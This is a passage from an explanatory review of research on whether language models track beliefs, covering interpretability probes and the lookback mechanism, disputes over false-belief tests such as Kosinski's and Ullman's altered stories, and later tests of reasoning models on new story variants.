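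One of their examples is a machine that cycles through three states. It prints 0 in the first, 1 in the second, and the result of a coin flip in the third. An observer who begins with no information and sees "0, 1" can be certain that the coin flip is next. After "1, 0", the machine is equally likely to be in the first or second state. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 following "0, 1" and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 following "1, 0". A network that kept only its prediction for the next symbol could not distinguish the two cases and would predict less well one step later. Training a network to predict one token at a time can therefore reward it for keeping information about the more distant future.

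Shai and colleagues trained very small transformers, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, on two other artificial processes, one with three hidden states and one with five. For every input, they calculated the observer's exact probabilities with Bayes' rule and fitted a linear regression to predict them from the transformer's vectors. With the three-state process, the possible probabilities form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered it. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

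The five-state process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. As with the coin-flipping machine, different histories can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Here the distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between the observer's full sets of probabilities (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The representation was spread across the layers, with none containing all of it.

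This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a network to infer a hidden state with appropriate uncertainty. But Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the network, and they say they haven't tested whether it uses the probabilities for Bayesian updating. They also point out that natural language would need more hidden states than a vector has dimensions, so a language model could at most keep a compressed version of the probabilities. They expect the theory to extend to different users, whom a model would have to identify from context, but that is much harder than tracking a process with five states.

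### Telling a character's belief from the facts

To follow a false-belief story, a model has to track what a character believes separately from what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model. They used stories from BigToM, a set of short false-belief tests. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each input was a story followed by a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. The probes had to determine whether Noor believed the statement and whether it was true.

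Many attention heads carried information about the facts. Most were no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. The "self" in the paper's title refers to the factual label, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as the model's own belief. The probe does not support a claim that strong. The label records only what an all-knowing reader would say about the pitcher, and *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that an internal state must do more than carry information to be a belief.

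The intervention adds a fixed amount to the output of selected heads:

new activity = old activity + α × s × d

Here d is a direction taken from a probe, s is how much the activity normally varies along that direction, and α is the strength of the push. Zhu and colleagues tried several directions and then asked the model what the character believed, with two answers to choose from. Mistral's results were as follows:

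| Direction of the push | Correct when the character saw the event | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without a push, Mistral did worse than guessing when the character had missed the event. Pushing it along the last direction doubled its accuracy on these stories, while pushing it along the random one made no difference. Some of this gain could come from a bias towards whatever is actually false, which would also explain the lower accuracy when the character saw everything. But a bias alone would not have nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral answered correctly in both versions. The bias explanation looks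 more plausible for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The same kind of push raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories it answered correctly in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 percent.

### The lookback mechanism, step by step

Steering shows that a direction matters without showing how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole route in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger assistant model from 2024. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in four steps:

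1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, the first object and the first drink, and marks Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second of each. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle into the vector for "beer", where they work like an address label. It does the same with Carla, the cup and "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, a colon. Attention matches them to the label on "beer" and brings back only the mark "first drink".
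4. The model then looks for the drink with that mark, copies the word "beer" to the colon, and gives it as the answer.

The last two steps are the "lookbacks". Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn this roundabout method because it processes the story before the questions appear, so it helps to label information for later instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

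The most persuasive intervention targets the layers between the two lookups. Suppose the question is about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is coffee. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues took the colon's vector from the run on the second story and put it into the run on the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected, because the model turns this vector into its next word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the colon's vector contained only the mark "first drink" at that stage, and not yet a particular drink. In the original story, that mark leads to the beer. If the model had simply associated Carla with a drink, the swap would not be expected to produce "beer".

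Each of these experiments used 80 cases. Similar swaps located the marks on characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 and the address labels in layers 33 to 38.

Some stories also say who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he should believe that the cup contains coffee, and if he can't, the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback for this. Up to layer 23, they could change "unknown" to the drink by swapping only the vectors of the sentences about who can see whom. After layer 31, swapping only the vectors of the question and answer worked. In between, the change required both swaps, as expected if the model was matching a label on one side with a copy on the other. They are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but it is probably the mark of the observed character.

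These stories are easier than the Sally and Anne task in that the model never has to name a false belief. A character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. The prompt also states the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. When a story has no sentences about who can see whom, a model could do well just by tracking who put what in which container. The same two lookups would presumably also answer a question about what Bob put in the bottle, which doesn't involve his beliefs.

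### General or narrow representations

Zhu and colleagues lean toward the view that models have a general representation of belief and use it wherever a character's perspective matters. In Mistral, the heads that did best on one kind of question tended to do well on others, and they pointed in similar directions. Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with questions about beliefs to other tasks. It raised accuracy on predicting a mistaken character's actions from 30 to 40 percent, about as much as a direction found on that task itself. Prakash and colleagues found the lookbacks in two further models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also have preliminary evidence that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers BigToM questions, which do involve false beliefs, in a similar way and at similar layers.

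Alternatively, models may hold several narrower representations, each suited to a familiar kind of task. When Mistral had to infer a belief from an action, a direction borrowed from another task raised the share of stories where it got both versions right from 16 to only 22 percent, while a direction found on the belief-from-action task itself raised it to 41 percent. All of these tasks used the same set of stories, so even successful transfer is weak evidence about stories of another kind. Prakash and colleagues report that Llama encodes the same information in significantly different parts of its vectors for BigToM than for their own stories. With a third character added to the stories, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none was consistently right once the stories specified who could see whom.

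The two readings may each be partly right about different things. The method of marking items and looking them up appears in several models and more than one set of stories, so it seems fairly general, but it is not specific to beliefs. The encoding it works on appears to be less general. None of these experiments shows that a direction found in one set of stories controls the answers in an unrelated set, including stories where the model has to work out for itself who could have seen what. Claiming a general representation of belief in the stronger sense would call for that kind of evidence.

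It is also unclear how widespread the mechanism is. Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models on their stories and analysed the only three, all assistants, that scored above 80 percent both with and without the sentences about who can see whom. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 87 percent without those sentences but only 43 percent with them, compared with 96 and 91 percent for the assistant version. The base version may simply have had trouble following the instructions, but because the analysis covered only assistants, the lookbacks are not direct evidence of what pretraining alone produces.

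The experiments also don't show how much of a model's social reasoning depends on lookbacks. Prakash and colleagues intervened only on stories the model had answered correctly. This excluded few of their stories, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct got more than 90 percent of them right, but it leaves harder cases unexplained. When a model gets an unfamiliar story wrong, it may have attached the wrong marks, failed to match them, or used some other method.

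## Standard false-belief tests and the small changes that break them

Researchers have mostly judged models' theory of mind by giving them stories and marking their answers. Between 2022 and 2025 they argued about what such answers prove, mainly for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but the same disagreements can come up whenever someone tests a newer model.

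### From near-chance scores to a claim of success

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories that follow the Sally and Anne pattern with random people, objects and containers. Some questions ask where a character will look for an object, and others where one character thinks another will look. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 percent. With some solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 90 to 100 percent of the factual questions about locations, but at best 60 percent of the questions about what characters thought.

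The GPT-3 models in this experiment were base models, so post-training can't explain the low scores. When the prompt contained only a few examples, the largest model tended to name the object's latest location, which is correct only if the character saw the move.

Sap and colleagues also used SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. GPT-3 answered 55 percent correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and people scored over 30 points higher. GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than on questions about anyone else, and it often seemed to answer for the wrong person. In one example, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question is what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 picked saving up for a vacation, which would make sense for Aubrey.

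A few months later, Kosinski (2023) reported nearly the opposite in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. In the March 2023 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent of his false-belief tasks, which he compared to the level of seven-year-olds, and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Kosinski thought an ability like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. This is close to the argument that predicting human text rewards modelling people, but he offered test scores as evidence for it.

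That same month, Sap and colleagues added an appendix on newer models. GPT-4 scored 79 percent on SocialIQa, within ten points of people, but only 59 percent on ToMi's questions about beliefs. They drew no firm conclusion from the SocialIQa score because OpenAI had reported that GPT-4's training data included part of a test collection that contains SocialIQa.

GPT-4 was almost perfect on one set of false-belief stories and little better than guessing on another. Kosinski's stories were short and written by a person, and the model only had to finish a sentence. ToMi's stories include irrelevant events, its questions sometimes concern beliefs about beliefs, and GPT-4 had to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Neither paper tested GPT-4 on the other's stories, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. Still, the contrast already suggested that a score on one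 set of stories might not carry over to another.

### Eight altered stories

Ullman replied to Kosinski in 2023 with a more direct test. He took two of Kosinski's stories, about Sam's bag of popcorn and John's cat, and changed each in four ways. The changes mostly give the character a way to know the truth, or at least remove the reason for the false belief. He tested GPT-3.5, which had the best results in the version of Kosinski's paper he was answering, and measured the probabilities of possible next words as Kosinski had. On the original stories, GPT-3.5 had given a 99 percent probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag and 98 percent to the basket as where John thinks the cat is.

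Each story has two questions about the character's state of mind. The first is about what the character believes. In the popcorn story, the second is about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. In the cat story, it is about where the character will look.

| Change to the story | Answer that makes sense | Wrong answer, first question | Wrong answer, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is "made of transparent plastic" | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
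| "Sam cannot read" | Not chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the false label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | The box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is "on" the containers, not in them, and John looks around | The box | 97% | 74% |
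| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | The box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | The box | 99% | 54% |

These changes barely affected GPT-3.5's answers to the first question. It still predicted "chocolate" for the bag and the old place for the cat, much as it had in the originals. Ullman also varied the story with the transparent containers. The errors persisted when John carefully looked around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

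The question about Mark is perhaps the most damaging, because it requires only the assumption that someone who has just put a cat in a box will think it is there, and no knowledge of glass or labels. Ullman suggests that a model exposed to many stories like Sally and Anne's might have learned that people look for things in the wrong place, and apply this to everyone in the story.

Some of the items are less clear tests than others. The sentence "They don't know what happened in the room when they were away" now applies to Mark as well as John. It is literally true of Mark, since nothing happened after he left, but a reader could take it as a hint that his knowledge is out of date. In the story where Sam can't read, she can't see into the bag either, so she has no reason to expect popcorn. A model should spread its probability over many possible contents, so a confident "popcorn" would have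 been a mistake too.

GPT-3.5 answered the second question about the transparent bag correctly. It gave "popcorn" a 58 percent probability of being what Sam loves eating, and "chocolate" 36 percent. Ullman had originally reported an error here as well, but he later traced it to an accidental extra space in his prompt, just before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. With the extra space, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" the highest probability, at 53 percent.

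A blank space does not affect what Sam can see, so this is further evidence that GPT-3.5's answers depended on irrelevant details. It also weakens conclusions drawn from any single prompt, including Ullman's own. The very high probabilities on the first question are less likely than the 53 percent to be accidents of this kind. However, Ullman tested each change on only one story and did not list every case he had tried.

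GPT-3.5's answers about what a character believed did not fit well with its answers about what the character would feel or do. It put the probability that Sam believed the clear bag held chocolate at 95 percent, yet rated popcorn likelier than chocolate as the food she was delighted to find. It put the probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket near 100 percent, but the probability that he would look there at only 54 percent. If the model had inferred the character's belief and used it for both answers, they would probably agree more closely.

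### What one failure can show

Ullman thinks the eight failures matter despite Kosinski's high average, because averages are the wrong measure here. Suppose somebody claims that a machine has learned to multiply, while others suspect that it has memorized a list of answers. It gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody should report a success rate above 99 percent, because only the hard problem distinguishes the two hypotheses. A general method for multiplying would also work on larger numbers.

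This is a good argument against averaging, but it works only if the general method would have avoided the failure. Plenty of people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they lose track of a digit. Similarly, failing an altered story is evidence against theory of mind only if someone with theory of mind would find the story easy. In 2023 Ullman assumed his stories were easy in this sense, based on research with children, and did not test people on them.

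Kosinski also posed a dilemma, which Ullman paraphrases. If models pass the standard tests, we must either accept that they have theory of mind or admit that the tests do not measure it, in which case psychologists should worry about their results with children. Ullman first answers that the premise was false in 2023, because GPT-3.5 did not really pass. But he expected later models to do better, including on his own altered versions of the tests, so he also gave an answer that would hold if they did.

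The second answer is that we can trust the tests for people and still doubt them for machines. When we judge minds, we consider the process behind an answer as well as the inputs and outputs. Ullman's example is a recorded voice that wishes passers-by a nice day whenever a sensor detects them. Ignoring the recording isn't rude, though ignoring a person who said the same words would be. Children receive far less language than a model does and probably have a different internal structure, so the same correct answer can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child and weak evidence in a model.

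This gets Ullman out of the dilemma, but if no score could be enough, behavioural tests of this kind can count against a model without ever settling the question in its favour. Positive evidence would have to come partly from the model's internals, as in the lookback experiments on Llama. Ullman believes that any human mental ability, including theory of mind, could in principle be reproduced in silicon, but he recommends starting from a strong presumption that a language model has not acquired theory of mind.

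### Stricter scoring and human comparisons

Kosinski revised his tasks twice in 2023 on reviewers' advice and gave the paper a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The main addition is a set of true-belief controls, versions of each story where the character has no reason to be wrong. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September of that year, so the models are unlikely to have seen them.

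In changed versions of the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin calls and tells her what the bag contains. In changed versions of the cat story, John sees the move, Mark tells him about it, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the same place. A model that always expects people to be mistaken would pass the original stories and fail the changed ones.

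The false-belief story and its three controls each also have a reversed version, in which popcorn and chocolate (or the box and the basket) change places. That makes eight stories per task. Each comes with one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model has to complete all sixteen prompts correctly to solve the task. The journal version, published in late 2024, keeps the rule that a model must solve all eight stories, and reports the same scores:

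| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks, without controls | Revised tasks, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003, November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | – | 75% |

The last column shows results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Kosinski compares its 75 percent score with the average for six-year-olds in an analysis of 178 earlier studies. The comparison is rough because those children took different tests with more lenient scoring.

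For GPT-3.5, the controls confirm much of what Ullman suspected. It solved 24 of the 40 revised tasks when the controls were not counted, but it failed at least one control in 16 of those 24. Its earlier score of 90 percent had depended heavily on the character being wrong in every task.

The all-or-nothing rule may make the gap between the models look larger than it is on individual prompts. If errors were independent, a model that got 98 percent of prompts right would solve about 72 percent of the tasks, while one that got 90 percent right would solve only about 19 percent. Real errors are not independent, since a model that answers as if every belief were false will fail the same controls repeatedly. Still, GPT-3.5's score of 20 percent does not mean that it got most prompts wrong, and guessing between two answers would solve only one task in 65,536.

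GPT-4's successes are harder to dismiss. Kosinski also showed it the popcorn story one sentence at a time, sampling 1,000 continuations at each step. After the first sentence, which only mentions a bag of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell a friend about popcorn. "Chocolate" became more likely once the story introduced the false label, and practically certain once it was clear that Sam does not look inside. A fixed habit of quoting the label would explain this gradual shift poorly, and would not explain why GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 88.5 percent of the time when Sam opened the bag first.

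Kosinski also used the revised paper to answer Ullman. He objects that Ullman altered only two of the forty tasks, and that failing a few tasks doesn't show whether a model can solve others, or what proportion of them. He also thinks models can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. GPT-3.5 might have failed the stories with transparent containers because it lacked the concept of transparency, just as underprivileged children once failed an intelligence test item because they did not know what a regatta was.

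The first objection is fair about the numbers, but Ullman wanted to know what produced the successes, not how often they occurred, and a few well-chosen failures can help with that. In 2023, Shapira and colleagues applied his changes to more of Kosinski's stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8 percent right when the container was transparent. The second objection is plausible for transparent containers, and a similar one about spatial relations might apply to the cat that sits on the box. Ullman mentions scene understanding and relational reasoning as possible causes there. But neither version explains why GPT-3.5 ignored a trusted friend or answered wrongly about Mark.

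The only way to judge whether the altered stories are easy is to give them to people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a broad set of tests. Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that the team wanted a more systematic approach after the dispute over Kosinski's results. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models alike scored close to the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories. These stories could therefore no longer distinguish the models from people or from each other.

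GPT-4 also matched or exceeded people at understanding indirect requests and misdirection, but it had trouble recognizing faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful or embarrassing without realizing it. LLaMA2 did better than people at this. Strachan and colleagues then ran follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant fact. They found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and may have come from a bias towards treating speakers as ignorant. The GPT models could make the inference but had a strong tendency to avoid committing to a conclusion.

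Strachan's group found that people also do worse when the container is transparent, so some of the difficulty evidently lies in the stories. Hu and colleagues cite this finding against the assumption that such changes wouldn't affect people, which they attribute to Ullman's 2023 paper among others. Ullman is one of Hu's two co-authors, so this partly corrects his own earlier view. Hu and colleagues add that the models still did significantly worse than people, and that difference still needs explaining.

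A model meant to simulate people should make the same mistakes they do, about as often. Ullman's table shows GPT-3.5 making one particular mistake almost every time. Without human answers to the same eight stories, we can't tell how far that was from human behaviour, though the gap was probably very large for most of the stories.

### Taking the transparent container apart

A model that thinks Sam expects chocolate in a clear bag of popcorn may be failing at any of several steps. It might not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. It might not infer that a person who reads a label also looks at what is behind it, or that a person who looks at something recognizes it. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes by adding one missing inference at a time to the story. If the model's score rises when an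 inference is added, failing to make that inference was probably part of the problem.

Pi and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on fourteen stories based on Kosinski's tasks. In their example, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model then has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each story was run twenty times per version, giving 280 answers in each cell of this table. Guessing would give 50 percent.

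| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside of" it | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
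| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what it says | – | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

Scores of about 20 percent are well below what guessing would give, so the models' answers strongly favored the label even though the container was transparent. GPT-3.5 had answered this type of question correctly about Ullman's popcorn bag. Given these scores, that one success was probably not typical, although Ullman used a different version of the model.

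Explaining transparency did not help. Pi and colleagues note that the models might still understand the word poorly, but if that had been the main obstacle, as Kosinski suggested it might be, telling them that anyone could see inside should have made some difference. Mentioning that the character looks at the container did help, but both models stayed below 50 percent. Whether she looked before or after reading the label made little difference, which counts against another explanation, that the models just repeat whatever the story mentioned last.

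The large jump came when the story stated that she recognizes what is inside. Pi and colleagues then tested two less interesting explanations for it on GPT-4. The added sentence puts more words between the label and the answer, so they wrote a sentence of about the same length in which she recognizes what the label says. GPT-4 got only 27 percent right. The sentence also draws attention to her mental state, so they wrote one in which she visualizes the contents, and GPT-4 got 56 percent. Both effects exist, then, but neither is large enough to account for 90 percent. (By the time of these follow-up tests, OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5, which is why its column has gaps.)

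Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognizes its contents. They think it was doing more than matching the stories to familiar ones, because it did better on reworded stories that were no closer to the standard tests than the versions it had failed. But they also consider this inference part of theory of mind. Knowing what people learn by looking is important for working out what they believe, so GPT-4's ability was still less robust than a person's.

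This second point limits how much the experiment counts in the model's favor. Telling the model that Anna recognizes the ice cream practically tells it what she believes, so it only has to use this and ignore the label. GPT-4 could do that and GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't. But GPT-4 needed help inferring a person's belief from their situation, which is most of what a false-belief task is supposed to test.

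Kosinski's controls may have been easier for the same reason. In his version, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, which is a common way to tell readers that a character knows the contents. In Ullman's, the bag is transparent and the reader has to work out that Sam would notice the popcorn. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different prompts, but it would account for why GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's controls and still failed four out of five stories about transparent containers.

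Pi and colleagues studied only one of Ullman's eight changes. Their results do not explain the answers about Mark, or why GPT-3.5 disregarded the friend's testimony even though the story states that Sam believes her friend.

### What such tests should measure

Hu and colleagues favour tests that reveal how a model reaches its answers, and they regard altered stories as a step in the right direction. But they worry that the alterations add "auxiliary demands", their term for anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A transparent bag requires some physical reasoning, and an additional character requires more memory. As models improve, researchers need harder stories to find any failures, and harder stories usually have more of these demands. Bloom and German had earlier made much the same complaint about false-belief tests for young children.

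Converting the puppet show to text creates another difficulty. A child watching a scene can ignore an irrelevant object, but readers assume that a writer mentioned it for a reason. Hu and colleagues imagine a story about a transparent bag, with the added detail that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside. This is true of most bags, but a reader may wonder why the writer included it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. They also cite a story from Shapira's tests in which a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled. That word may lead the reader to expect a confused character, even though the engineer in the story learns from her boss what the drive contains. Post-training might make this worse if it teaches assistants to treat every detail of a prompt as important.

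Models can also be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. This shortcut is fairly easy to block by changing the objects and places. Hu and colleagues describe a problem that is much harder to deal with, "training away", where a company updates its model on the examples that earlier versions failed. They compare this to a multiplication program that stores the right answer each time it makes a mistake, so its score keeps rising without it ever learning to multiply.

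Ullman declined to publish a program for generating altered stories because he foresaw that a model could train on those stories and pass the tests without anyone learning what the model had understood. In a footnote, he apologizes to future researchers because the eight stories he did publish were likely to have the same effect.

The same problem affects a proposal in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) responding to Kosinski's journal article. They suspect that developers explicitly trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, and they suggest using a transparent container to check. They argue that a model that still infers a false belief has probably learned the pattern of the test. But the human errors that Strachan's group found, and the gains from rewording that Pi and colleagues found, show that this mistake can have other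 causes. A correct answer would not rule out such training either, because stories with transparent containers had been public for two years by 2025.

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers use openly available models that no longer change, state what other abilities each test requires, and include control conditions to check whether a model has them. They also recommend measuring human performance on the same items instead of assuming that people score perfectly. How strict a test should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to understand a model should isolate the ability as far as possible. Someone who plans to use it where mistakes could hurt people may reasonably insist that it handle complicated situations, whatever the reason for a failure. Simulating people for research seems closer to the second case. If a simulated shopper overlooks what is plainly visible in a clear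 package, the results will be wrong whether the model misunderstands beliefs or packaging.

For the scientific question, Hu and colleagues prefer tests that keep the principle and change the situation. Their example is AGENT, a set of tests based on the idea that people and animals avoid unnecessary effort. A model may learn from scenes where a figure crosses a bridge over a pit instead of walking around it, and then have to judge scenes where a figure goes through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around it. Memorized facts about bridges would help little with the new scenes, but a model that has learned something about effort and goals should do well.

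## Whether step-by-step reasoning removes the failures

Most of the models in the altered-story experiments had to answer immediately. To do this, a model must work out who saw what, infer the character's belief and choose the first word of its answer in a single pass through its layers. In the Llama model that Prakash and colleagues traced, two simple lookups took up a large part of the network. If a story needs more steps than fit into one pass, the model may answer according to how such stories usually end.

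Writing the steps down eases this limit, because the model reads what it has written when it makes its next prediction. For the Sally and Anne story, it might write that Sally put the marble in the basket, that she left, and that Anne moved it while she was away. After that, "basket" is much easier to predict. The model can also spell out an inference it would otherwise skip. In Pi's experiments, for example, GPT-4 missed that someone who looks at a clear container recognizes what is inside. But this only works if the model writes down the step that matters. If it leaves out what a character can see, it will still reach the same wrong answer.

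Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its steps, often with a worked example, and researchers can do this with any model. Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Two papers from early 2026 tested one method each and seem to disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

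### Reasoning models on new stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report the more optimistic results in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested four reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They could switch reasoning off completely only in Claude, so it is the only model they could compare directly with and without reasoning.

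On older psychological tests, reasoning made little difference because Claude had little room to improve. It got full marks on the Sally and Anne stories with or without it, including those about what one character thinks another believes. It did equally well either way on the Strange Stories, which involve lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs. On a test with long chains of beliefs about beliefs, it scored 100 percent with reasoning and 92 percent without.

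De Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of Ullman's eight changes, in case the models had memorized his altered stories. In one, Jake finds a see-through cardboard box that contains toys but is labeled "nike shoes". A response earned a full point if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and half a point if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

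The table adds up the published scores, which cover seven of the eight stories, with two questions per story. It separates the two stories in which the moved object is in plain view.

| Model | Five other stories (out of 10) | Two stories with the object in plain view (out of 4) | Total (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
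| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 7 |

On the five other stories, the reasoning models made few mistakes. Claude, GPT-5 and R1 all got full marks on the story about the see-through shoe box. In 2023, GPT-4 had mostly answered according to the label, even when the story said that anyone could see inside. This is a real improvement on stories the models can't have memorized word for word. There are no scores for the story that asks about the person who moved the object.

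Without reasoning, Claude got six half marks and no zeros on the five stories, losing three points in total. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box himself and then writes "nike shoes" on it. Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there.

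So Claude could apparently find the right answer without the extra reasoning, but not reliably. The follow-up question "Why?" may also have helped. Claude seems to have taken it as a hint, since its second reply began by agreeing that its first answer deserved questioning. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on these stories on its first try, which suggests that the 10 to 7 comparison understates the difference between its first answers with and without reasoning. However, fourteen questions to one model are a very small experiment.

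### The objects in plain view

In the first of the two stories that nearly every model failed, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. In the second, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both stories, Adu should be able to see the flower in its new place when he comes back. Only GPT-5 earned any credit, getting half a point for each question about the aquarium.

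In its reasoning about the suitcase, Claude listed the events in the right order, called the story a classic false-belief task, and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It never considered what Adu would see when he walked in. Writing out the reasoning may even have strengthened the habit that Ullman suspected in GPT-3.5 in this case, since Claude identified the type of story and then gave the usual answer.

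De Haan and colleagues instead think these changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the room, and that a model working from words would need many more steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly remarks that language models have never seen a transparent bag. This explanation is plausible for R1, which handles only text, but less so for GPT-5 and Claude, which can also process images. It also doesn't explain why the see-through shoe box was easy. The shoe box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while the aquarium story leaves the reader to work out that Adu will notice the flower. The models may therefore be missing the inference from what is visible to what somebody knows, which was also GPT-4's main difficulty in Pi's experiments.

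The wording of the stories may also cause some of the failures. Both say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question is where he "will look for" the flower, which suggests that he hasn't spotted it. In Ullman's version with the cat on a box, John looks around the room. Adu only enters, so a reader who imagines him in the doorway could reasonably answer that he still thinks the flower is on the chest. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on the stories, and Strachan's group had already found that people do worse when containers are transparent. People would probably still score well above zero, but nobody has measured the gap.

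### More reliable answers or a new ability

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust in finding the right answer and does not give them a fundamentally new way of thinking about minds. They draw on an earlier finding by Yue and others that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find answers its base model could already produce some of the time. That work measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

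pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model gets a story right in 30 percent of attempts, and the reasoning model trained from it does so in 90 percent. The reasoning model is three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But given ten attempts, the base model has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so it could evidently already solve the story. If training had added a new ability, the reasoning model would solve stories that the base model almost never solves, even with many attempts.

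De Haan and colleagues leave this test for future work. Claude with its reasoning switched off is also not a base model, since it has been through the rest of post-training. Their conclusion fits the half marks well, but the evidence for it is indirect. They also acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays may not be what determined its answer.

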